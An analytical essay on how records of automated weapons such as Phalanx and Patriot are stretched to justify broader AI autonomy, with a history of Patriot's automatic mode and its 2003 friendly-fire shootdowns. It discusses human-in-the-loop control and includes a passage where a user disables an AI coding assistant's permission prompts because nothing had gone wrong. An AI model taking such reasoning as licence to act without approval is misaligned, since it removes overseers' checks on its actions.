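# Precedent creep: how existing automation is used to justify broader AI autonomy

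## The automated systems most often cited as precedents

For decades, some machines have acted without a person approving each action. Guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles, air defence batteries launch interceptors, and autopilots hold airliners on course. People who want to give artificial intelligence (AI) more freedom to act often cite these machines as precedents. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the autonomous weapons company Anduril, did so in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk from April 2025 (Luckey, 2025). When an interviewer remarked that many defence systems already have an autonomous mode, Luckey agreed and told critics that Pandora's box was already open. He said that radar-seeking missiles had opened it before the Vietnam War, that American destroyers can fire on targets by themselves, and that almost every US warship carries a gun that shoots down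 missiles and drones.

Those who argue from existing automation reason that because machines already do a task alone, people may justifiably grant them more autonomy, or autonomy over more things. How strongly an old machine supports the case for a new one depends on what the old machine does by itself, where, and for how long.

Precedent creep is the widening of a claim from "this narrow system may act alone" to "AI systems in general may", without new evidence for the wider claim. The phrase has no settled technical meaning. The nearest established idea comes from law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, part of a 2003 law review article on slippery slopes, describes how small steps can extend a precedent beyond its original terms, because legal rules are often vague at the margins. Arguing from existing automation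 does not always involve creep, since citing an old ship gun in favour of a slightly better one widens the claim very little.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

A warship takes four steps to shoot down a missile flying low towards it. A radar detects the object. A person or a machine classifies it as a missile rather than an airliner or a friendly jet. A person or a machine then decides whether to shoot and, if so, the ship fires.

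Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, and it can occur at any of the four steps. If a computer finds and labels the missile but an officer decides and fires, the ship is already highly automated. Autonomy is a system's capacity to select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The ship's defences are autonomous when they can go from the radar echo to the shot while the officer only watches.

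With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. If the officer overseeing a ship's defensive gun hesitates, a gun that needs approval won't fire and an incoming missile may hit the ship, while a gun that only allows a veto will fire whether the object is a missile or something else. Some weapons leave the human out of the loop, so nobody can intervene after launch.

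Speed is the usual reason for moving the human from in the loop to on the loop. Rapier, a British air defence system, needs six seconds from detection to launch, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Speed also weakens supervision. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators of such systems may be unable to stop a wrong shot in time, although they can shut the system down before it fires again.

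Writers disagree on what "autonomy" means, which matters for arguments from precedent. John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reserves the word for systems that no one can guide or stop. Scharre and Horowitz use it more loosely and warn that it means nothing until one names the task. A toaster and a land mine both run unsupervised using a simple mechanical switch, but they perform very different tasks, and the land mine's is lethal. They also distinguish a machine's freedom from supervision from its sophistication, since people often call both "autonomy". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses a still broader sense, in which a person gives the system a goal and it works out the route, the target and the method of attack. A ship gun that its crew can still stop is autonomous in Scharre and Horowitz's sense but not in Hawley's,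 and it is far from able to work out its own way to a goal. An argument that shifts from Scharre and Horowitz's sense to the goal-seeking one can seem to have the support of a forty-year record when it has none.

### What each system does alone

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons tend to cite the same machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for AI weapons to be certified before the military awards contracts, lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot systems, and radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy.

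Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that first went to sea in 1980, as a last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the gun, describes the whole sequence as automatic, from searching for a target to checking whether the gun has destroyed it. The system classifies targets in a very simple way. According to SIPRI, it works out whether an object is approaching, whether its path will hit the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship within a set band of speeds, which the crew can adjust. Guns of this kind seldom carry electronic equipment to recognise friendly aircraft. At its full rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, Phalanx empties its magazine in about 21 seconds.

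The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator can do this when too many missiles are coming in at once.

Aegis is a far larger combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) calls it a total weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Luckey is right that it can fire by itself. But Aegis has offensive as well as defensive uses, and SIPRI reports that navies reserve its full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Its record in that mode therefore comes from this narrow use, not from the full range of what the system can do.

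Patriot defends areas on land against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise firing, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, stresses in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the area they defend.

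One of the two kinds of radar-seeking weapon, the anti-radiation missile, homes in on the signals of an enemy radar. In Horowitz's account, a pilot judges that a particular radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, finds the radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and nobody would find out in time if the radar were on the roof of a school. But a person chose the target, and Work explains that the Pentagon counts weapons as semi-autonomous when a person has selected the target beforehand. The anti-radiation missile, Luckey's first example, is therefore a weak precedent for letting machines select targets, though a fair one for letting them act when people can no longer intervene.

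The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives into a target it finds. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, and the weapon selects the individual radar. Operators cannot recall the original Harpy, and a newer version can stay in the air for nine hours. In 2017 SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets entirely on their own, all of them Israeli. Three of the four also let an operator keep control, and their users seem to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences.

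The standard civilian example is the aircraft autopilot. Pilots set a route, a height and a speed, and the autopilot works the controls to hold them. Scharre and Horowitz note that modern airliners offer a high degree of automation in every phase of a flight. An autopilot may run for hours, but trained pilots sit at the controls throughout and can switch it off. In some military aircraft, an automatic system takes over the controls if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

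| System | What it acts on without further approval | Where and for how long | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Missiles and fast aircraft heading for the ship | Close to the ship, in bursts of seconds | The ship's crew |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Around the ship, while the crew leaves the mode on | The ship's crew |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Aircraft and missiles that fit its rules | Over a defended area, while the crew leaves the mode on | The battery's crew |
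| Anti-radiation missile | A radar that the pilot has chosen | One flight | Nobody after launch |
| Harpy | Any radar of a listed type | A preset area, for hours | Nobody after launch |
| Airliner autopilot | Route, height and speed that the pilots have set | Most of a flight | The pilots |

### The limits they share

All the weapons in the table attack only a few kinds of target, and all of those are objects. Very little else looks like a missile flying at a ship, which is a large part of why such simple tests work. The same does not hold when the targets are people. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that detects human beings, could originally do everything from warning to firing on its own. SIPRI recounts that prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. The maker added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun, and reported that every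 customer used it.

The risk of letting a weapon act autonomously also depends on where it is used. Work describes CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979 that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them with no human involved. The risk of a wrong attack was very low, but the mine's ability to identify targets was only part of the reason. No civilians travel at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields lay. When the US military brought Phalanx ashore, it did not assume that permission at sea carried over, even though the gun was basically the same. The land version can engage only incoming projectiles in the air, while the ship version can also fire on fast boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

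The limit on time has the clearest exceptions. Phalanx fires for seconds, but the Harpy searches for hours without supervision, and an autopilot flies for hours with a great deal of it. The Pentagon has treated long searches as a danger in themselves. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering munition, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched a library of approved targets. Its tests succeeded, but Work writes that defence leaders refused to field it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. According to SIPRI, cost and technical problems also contributed to the cancellation of such programmes.

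Finally, people wrote the rules these systems follow, so an engineer can state in advance which speeds and trajectories will lead Phalanx to fire. SIPRI finds that better radars and faster computers have improved the performance of air defence systems, but that their operating principle has not changed fundamentally since the Mark 56, which American engineers invented during the Second World War. Work, who favours adding AI to weapons, cites "eight decades of combat experience" in support, but also says that the US military has pursued autonomous weapons "only for rigidly prescribed situations". Both statements are fair, and together they imply that the eight decades of experience were with weapons limited to such situations.

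Some researchers doubt that even these limits have kept people properly in charge. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, accept that militaries operate air defence systems in controlled conditions, but argue that operators have slipped from active control into passive supervision, a task that looks small but is impossibly complex in practice. It is hard to tell how common this is. Tom Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the UK Parliament, that public sources generally show what a weapon could do alone but cannot confirm the operator's role in a strike.

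### How many states have them

SIPRI estimated in November 2017 that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems and that 63 of them had deployed more than one type. Bode and Watts repeated the figure in 2021 but took it from SIPRI, so the nine-year-old estimate still has only one source. Other counts are much lower. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive weapons with a human-supervised autonomous mode, and Horowitz spoke in 2026 of "basically 40 militaries" with autonomous weapons.

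The gap probably comes from what each of them counted. SIPRI's map covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems together, and the oldest model still in use at the time was a Soviet one from 1957. The figure of 89 is good evidence that the technology is ordinary, but it does not show that 89 governments let a machine fire without approval, much less that they have agreed to anything broader.

### Choosing what to compare

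A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. Suppose a teenager who has driven around a village for two years without an accident asks to borrow the car for a night drive over a snowy mountain pass. The risk seems tiny if the parents look at the teenager's own past trips, none of which were in snow. It seems much larger if they look at young drivers' first trips over icy passes. A person who cites Phalanx in favour of a drone that would search a town for enemy fighters makes the same kind of choice by classing both as autonomous weapons. If the two were grouped by their targets, surroundings and running time, they would rarely be in the same class. A Phalanx with a better radar would stay in the old class if it guarded the same sort of ship from the same sort of missile.

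## The argument from existing automation, premise by premise

Someone who cites the Phalanx gun in favour of a drone that hunts fighters in a town may be making one or more of four arguments. They may mean that such weapons are nothing new (novelty), that the gun has worked well (reliability), that anyone who tolerates the gun cannot consistently object to the drone (consistency), or that no rule could forbid the drone without also forbidding the gun (definition). All four start from the same facts about the same machines, but each needs a further premise, which the people using it often leave unstated.

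### Novelty

Luckey gave a plain example in his TED talk of April 2025. Before he came to destroyers and missiles, he said that people have spent thousands of years building weapons that do their violence long after the builder has walked away, and he listed pit traps, spike traps and anti-ship mines. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Weapons have long struck targets without a person approving each strike.
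2. New AI weapons would do the same.
3. A familiar practice needs no new rule.
4. Therefore new AI weapons need no new rule.

Luckey left the premise about familiar practices implicit, and he did not draw the conclusion. He asked people to judge "problem by problem" whether a use of force is ethical and whether someone takes responsibility for it, and he objected to rejecting a whole category of technology.

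Critics tell the same history. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called autonomy in lethal systems "a half-century-old reality" and asked Congress for a law about it. In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) trace almost the same history as Luckey, from pit traps through bear traps and land mines to Phalanx. They conclude that autonomous weapons are "here to stay", but also that if the public finds some military uses of AI unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions on them. Since people who agree on this history still disagree about whether to have a rule, the history alone cannot settle that question.

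The claim that familiar practices need no new rules is doubtful. The naval mine, one of Luckey's own examples, is one of the simplest autonomous weapons, and governments wrote rules for it over a century ago. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, cites a 1907 Hague convention, which recognised that mines and torpedoes should become harmless once they have served their purpose. If anything, a long history of use helps rule-makers, because they can see what has gone wrong.

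The argument from existing automation does answer one objection, that an AI weapon would cross a line nobody has crossed before. Luckey was responding to journalists who warn against opening Pandora's box, and it is a good response to them.

### Reliability

In the same paper, which diplomats received in April 2018, the United States drew on "existing State practice" and stated that smart weapons have reduced the risk of harm to civilians. It concluded that governments should therefore encourage innovation in autonomous weapons rather than try to stigmatise or ban it.

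1. Weapons with autonomous functions have reduced harm to civilians.
2. New weapons with more autonomy will share whatever produced that reduction.
3. Therefore the new weapons will reduce harm to civilians too.

The paper's most vivid case is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of the new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence that guidance helps bombs hit a target, but little evidence of how well a machine would choose one, because people had already chosen the bridge. The same is largely true of another of the paper's examples, an air-to-air missile that uses its own radar to find the target its operator intends.

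The CBU-105 is a closer precedent. This bomb releases smaller munitions that use their own sensors to find tanks and other armoured vehicles, instead of scattering explosives over an area. The paper gives no figure for how often they have targeted the wrong vehicle. Two of its other examples, both small precision weapons, were still in development in 2018, so they had no combat record.

The United States came close to conceding this difficulty when it noted, in the paper's closing paragraphs, that people often apply technology in ways "wholly unlike previous applications". It saw this as promising, since unfamiliar capabilities might bring new ways to protect civilians. They may, but the less a future weapon resembles today's, the less today's record can reveal about it, and the case for the weapon then has to rest on something else.

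The opposite version of this argument is that a new system will fail because an old one did. ARI cites air defence crews who, under time pressure, came to approve the machine's recommendations, and expects modern AI to make this worse. This argument also needs a bridging premise, that the new system shares whatever caused the old failure.

### Consistency

There is no moral high ground, Luckey told his audience, in refusing AI and so keeping mines that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armour. He was addressing people who already live with something cruder than what he proposes:

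1. You accept X.
2. Y is no worse than X in any way that matters.
3. Therefore you must accept Y.

This is hard to reject when Y replaces X and nothing else changes. A mine that spares buses is better than one that doesn't, if the army lays it in the same field. But an army that trusts its mines to spare buses may start laying them on roads, where it would never have put the old kind, and the total harm could rise even though each mine is an improvement. "No worse" therefore has to cover how people will use Y as well as how Y performs, and Luckey's example covers only performance.

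The listener can also respond by rejecting X. Many people who object to autonomous weapons never accepted land mines, and Sanders and Schneier point out that the world is still debating the ethics of mines. At best, the argument shows that accepting X is hard to reconcile with rejecting Y, without showing which of the two to change.

Sanders and Schneier themselves make a milder appeal to consistency. They write that the Pentagon buys products that kill people all the time, and that tanks, artillery and hand grenades don't come with "ethical guard rails", so it can reasonably demand AI that meets its needs. This is a fair point about what a weapons buyer wants, but it leaves out the feature of AI that is in dispute. A grenade needs no guard rails of its own partly because the soldier who throws it decides where it goes, and an autonomous weapon takes over some of that decision. They rely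 little on the comparison, since they look to the law for the limits that a manufacturer might otherwise set.

### Definition

Horowitz raised a drafting problem when he spoke to Schneider in March 2026. It is hard, he said, to discuss what AI should not do in weapons "without inadvertently wrapping in all of these existing weapons", by which he meant Phalanx and guided munitions. A stronger claim often grows out of this one:

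1. Phalanx and similar defences select and engage targets by themselves.
2. Those defences should stay legal.
3. Any rule against new autonomous weapons would forbid them too.
4. Therefore no such rule is acceptable.

Horowitz holds that the existing weapons are autonomous and worth keeping. He called it challenging, not impossible, to write a rule that spares them. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system shows the difficulty is real. It covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Phalanx fits that description, so a ban that borrowed the definition would remove it from many warships.

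But the argument depends on *any* rule doing this, so one counterexample defeats it. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Its proposal exempts defensive systems that cannot wait that long, so it would not affect Phalanx, and it lets commanders waive the requirement if they notify Congress. The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. Below about three seconds they understand almost nothing useful, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds may well be too short for a good decision, and ARI presents it only as a minimum.

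It is harder to say whether such an exemption would stay narrow. If a drone attacked a rocket crew moments before the crew could launch, the drone's owner could plausibly call the attack a time-critical defence.

Some replies to the argument from definition don't address it. ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the same UN meeting that a ban would not harm socially beneficial uses of autonomy, robotics or AI. That might reassure someone who builds rescue robots, but a ship's captain would still want to know whether the ban covered the ship's gun.

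### What critics should concede

Existing systems are real evidence. An inspector who assessed a new ship gun without considering how earlier automated guns had performed against missiles would be ignoring most of what is known about the subject. That is as much a mistake as using the old guns' record to justify a drone over a town. It can also lead to deaths, because a ship whose crew must approve every shot may not survive an attack by several missiles at once.

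The alternative to an autonomous weapon is also usually another weapon. Horowitz reminded Schneider that guided munitions replaced the area bombing of the Second World War, and that most people count this as progress. His current example was Ukraine, where Russian jamming kept cutting the link between pilots and their attack drones. Some Ukrainian drones can now finish the last kilometre without the link and hit a target of a permitted type. A rule requiring a person's approval up to the last moment would make those drones useless against an enemy who jams the link, and their users might turn to artillery instead.

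Horowitz also argues that nobody wants weapons to work more than the soldiers whose lives depend on them. This partly supplies the premise that the reliability argument lacks, since it suggests that armies will reject bad systems before they use them. It applies better to some failures than to others, because soldiers notice at once when an interceptor misses a missile coming at them, but may never learn that a weapon picked the wrong truck forty miles away. Horowitz himself says that bad systems would be difficult to reject in advance if they ran on language models, because it is hard to work out how to test them.

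### Distinguishing a precedent

Lawyers have long argued over how far a precedent reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a British example. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a consumer who fell ill because the bottle contained a dead snail. The maker could foresee the harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects.

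To distinguish a precedent is to accept the earlier decision and show that the new case differs in a material fact, meaning one on which that decision depended. For example, the courts applied a precedent about a bottle of ginger beer to a lift but not to a crane, because the material fact was the chance to inspect, not whether the objects were alike.

A person can therefore fully approve of Phalanx and still reject the drone over the town. They need only show that letting the gun fire on its own was acceptable because of a condition the drone lacks, such as surroundings in which almost nothing harmless looks like a target. Amodei reasoned similarly on behalf of the AI company Anthropic in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, allowing that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for defence but holding that current frontier AI is too unreliable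 to run them.

The comparison with legal precedent only partly holds. A judge may follow a precedent while doubting that it was right, because it is unfair to treat like cases differently. Consistency arguments appeal to the same sense of fairness, so the word "precedent" is nearly literal there. But a machine's track record matters only as far as it helps predict what the next machine will do, regardless of how many governments approved the old one.

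### Bartha's test for an analogy

Judges can look for the material facts in the reasons that earlier judges gave. A ship gun's record of seldom hitting the wrong thing comes with no such written reasons, so the material facts about a machine have to be found another way. The philosopher Paul Bartha has worked out a method for this.

An argument from analogy infers that a less familiar case, the target, plausibly has some feature because a familiar case, the source, has it and the two share other known features. Some similarities weaken the argument, so the common textbook advice to count the similarities and subtract the differences can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen, so in that respect it resembles the lakes more than the warmer Mars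 of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet the warmer Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold works against life and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it.

A similarity between two weapons can also weaken the case for the new one. Suppose a new weapon fires faster than its crew can check what it is firing at, as Phalanx does. This counts against the new weapon, because that speed is one of the things that make Phalanx dangerous.

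Bartha replaces the counting with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature of interest. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

If the feature of interest is a low rate of wrong attacks and the source is Phalanx, testing the prior association means identifying what keeps that rate low. Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship, the crew turns on the automatic mode when it expects an attack, and each engagement is over in seconds. The gun's calibre and the label "autonomous" are irrelevant. Potential for generalisation then depends on whether those conditions would hold for the new weapon. They mostly would for a laser on the same ship firing at the same missiles,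 although someone would have to test the laser and its software. They would not hold for the drone over the town, because most people there are not fighters, many of them resemble fighters from the air, and the search might go on for hours. The drone's designers could propose a different connection, such as a sensor that reliably tells a fighter from a farmer, but they would need evidence about the sensor that Phalanx cannot provide.

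The same test applies to critics. ARI maintains that modern AI, which learns its decision rules from data, differs fundamentally from the hand-written software in Aegis and Patriot, yet it cites Patriot as a warning. The two positions are compatible because the warning concerns people who have a few seconds to overrule a machine, and similar people will supervise the new weapons. A fault in Patriot's software would be much weaker evidence of faults in a language model.

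An analogy may also be strong enough to support a modest claim but too weak to support a larger one. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans confirmed this. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but they would not have justified skipping them. Likewise, an older weapon's good record can justify testing a new one long before it could justify using the new one in war.

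### Slippery slopes and other kinds of creep

Several older ideas lie close to precedent creep, and people easily confuse them with it.

A slippery slope is a prediction about decisions. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines it as a situation in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Opponents of a policy usually make the prediction. For example, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that the Pentagon's rejection of one company's limits on military AI could lead the world somewhere from which it cannot return, but it doesn't cite any older weapon. Precedent creep is instead a fault in an argument, usually a supporter's, and is still a fault even if nobody acts on it.

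The two often occur together, because the steps down a slippery slope need justification and an overextended precedent can provide it. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article by Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman, notes that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification.

Volokh explains how the overextension happens. American law lets people own certain words and images through copyright, trademark and the right of publicity, each of which has its own limits. Copyright, for instance, does not cover facts or ideas. Some judges and commentators have nonetheless concluded that the government may turn any information into property. Volokh argues that this happens because every new rule reinforces the principle they all share, while each limit belongs to one rule and gets no support from the others. The weapons that people cite as precedents fit this pattern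 well. Phalanx fires only at fast objects heading for its ship, the anti-radiation missile attacks a radar that a pilot has chosen, and the Harpy stays within a preset area. Someone who reads about all of them may forget the separate restrictions and remember that machines are allowed to attack by themselves.

Even a well-drawn distinction may not stop one exemption from leading to broader ones, as Volokh shows with a voting example from free speech law. The example is easy to adapt to weapons. Suppose nine officials have three options: require a person's approval for every shot, exempt only ship guns, or exempt all weapons.

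- Four officials want to exempt all weapons and would take the ship-gun exemption as second best.
- Three want to exempt ship guns only, and failing that would require approval for every shot.
- Two want approval for every shot, but they think it arbitrary to single out ship guns and would rather exempt everything than keep an arbitrary line.

A proposal to exempt all weapons at once loses by five votes to four. An exemption for ship guns passes by seven to two. A later proposal to extend it to all weapons then passes by six to three, because the two officials who dislike arbitrary lines now side with the four. Five of the nine would still prefer to go back to approval for every shot, but they lose their majority if even one of them feels bound by the earlier decision. An argument from consistency is most likely to move the two officials who dislike arbitrary lines, even though they wanted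 the strictest rule.

Function creep happens to a system rather than to an argument. In *The concept of function creep*, Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. For example, a city might install cameras to charge tolls, and the police might gradually start using them to follow suspects. An essay from the AI Now Institute treats such change as normal for algorithmic systems, since the possibility of giving them new functions is one of their core features. In precedent creep, the old system may keep doing exactly what it always did while people cite it to support a different one.

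The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. A group that normalises deviance relaxes its own standard because breaching it has not yet hurt anyone. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

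Schneider told Horowitz that Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, kept asking for permission to act and kept getting it. Schneider then found and turned on a setting that stops the requests, and reported that it had been "totally fine so far". This is a small example of dropping a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong. It would become precedent creep if Schneider went on to argue that AI agents in general don't need to ask permission.

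The land version of Phalanx is hard to classify using these distinctions. The US military took a gun that it had approved for ships and set it to defend bases against rockets and mortar rounds. The new use suggests function creep, but the change was open and deliberate, not imperceptible. Approval at sea very likely made approval on land easier, but only someone who objects to the gun on land would call that a slippery slope. The military did not relax its standard either, since the land gun has a shorter list of permitted targets than the ship gun, which can also fire on fast boats. On land, however, rounds that miss may fall on people, a danger that scarcely exists at sea. The United States notes that anti-aircraft guns often fire rounds that self-destruct in flight for this reason.

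The permission widened from sea to land, but the list of targets shrank to suit the new surroundings. A careful extension of a precedent should work this way, so it would be unfair to call this one precedent creep.

The judgment changes if someone cites the land gun as precedent for something it doesn't do. The American paper of 2018 lists the gun among the ways to protect civilians, because a base that can stop incoming rounds has more time for "a considered response" to the attack. That is a sensible point about this gun, but the gun only stops the rounds, and people use the time it gains to decide whether to shoot back and at whom. Someone who cited it in favour of a weapon that returns fire by itself would be using its record to justify automating a decision that it leaves to people.

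## Patriot, 1970s to 2003: a record carried into new conditions

When the US military moved the Phalanx gun from ships to land, it shortened the gun's list of targets to suit the new surroundings. The Army was also cautious when it brought the Patriot air defence system into service in 1984, and its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. But after Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, the Army came to trust the automatic mode in general. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

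By then the automatic mode had moved into new conditions twice. Its firing rules came from a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and its reputation from a war against a single type of missile.

### Firing rules from a nuclear defence

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a crewed control station. Its computers calculate the height, speed and path of each object the radar detects, classify the object as an aircraft or some type of missile, and show it as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew vetoes the shot.

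John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He describes its semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond Hawk, an earlier air defence system. He says the automatic mode was so different that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its firing rules came from, and was told they came from a system called Safeguard. Hawley offers no other evidence for this, so it is uncertain how much of Safeguard's logic Patriot inherited, but his comparison of the two systems' operating conditions holds either way.

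Safeguard was the first working American defence against ballistic missiles, rockets that arc upwards and then fall on their target. Once someone authorised it to engage, its computers ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this a reasonable choice for a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly would have been up there, and a wrong shot would have done little harm compared with a warhead that got through.

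Patriot had to work at much lower altitudes, where enemy missiles, enemy jets and friendly jets may all be in the air at once. A computer is considerably more likely to misidentify an object there, and a mistake can kill a friendly aircrew. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's rules were too brittle for these conditions, meaning they were reliable in expected situations but not in unusual or ambiguous ones. The automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, so Patriot's operators had few ways to influence the system's choices while it was running.

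Some people in the Army nonetheless wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to use Patriot. The 1984 guidance went against them, but the mode stayed in the system because it was available and a Cold War battle might have called for it.

### The disputed record of 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 crews used it against Scuds, crude missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. These interceptions were too fast and complicated for people to direct each step, so the crews switched the system to automatic mode.

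President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The Army first claimed that Patriot had stopped 45 of 47. Over the following year it cut its estimate to 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, according to Fred Kaplan's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (Slate, 2003).

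Other estimates were far lower. Kaplan reports 9 per cent from the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, and 2 per cent from the Israeli military. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that Patriots had brought down at most four of 47 Scuds. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), produced the first analyses to expose the poor performance. The argument was still going on eight years after the war, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) compared two official Army studies with the work of two MIT scientists. A low figure can mean that interceptors missed, or only that nobody could find strong evidence of a hit, so the true rate may lie above the lowest estimates. But the Army's first figure is hard to defend, because the Army itself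 abandoned it within about a year.

The dispute was about how often Patriot destroyed a Scud that was really there. A battery that hit every Scud could still mistake a friendly jet for a missile. The 1991 evidence on that risk was thin but mildly worrying. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, yet Hawley heard several reports of close calls in automatic mode.

Hawley writes that the Army came home from the war too pleased with Patriot and grew complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known hazards of automation in air defence, and he unsuccessfully urged the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode. The Army then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. There is reason for some caution, since Hawley's account shows him to have been right, but British and American investigators later found independently that the Army had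 trained its crews to trust the system.

The war had also shown that Patriot could fail when it ran for longer than its makers expected. In the last days of the fighting, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made the system track missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. A missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second moves 150 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a small timing error can put the radar's prediction in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

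### The sky over Iraq in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war and published a summary of its classified findings. In that war, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

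Patriot did its main job, missile defense, well. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it defended, and the Board concluded that it intercepted eight and probably the ninth. The missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. They were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had, so they may have been easier targets, though the Board thought their short range made them somewhat demanding.

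The difficulty was the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile, while about 60 Patriot batteries monitored the sky. A system's operating conditions are the situations it is used in and how often each occurs. Safeguard's designers had expected large numbers of enemy warheads, but Patriot's crews in 2003 were watching mostly friendly aircraft. The Board pointed out that batteries could have observed these aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error might lead to a shootdown.

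A battery relied partly on identification friend or foe (IFF) to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The battery sent an aircraft a coded signal, and equipment on the aircraft replied automatically. The encrypted version performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

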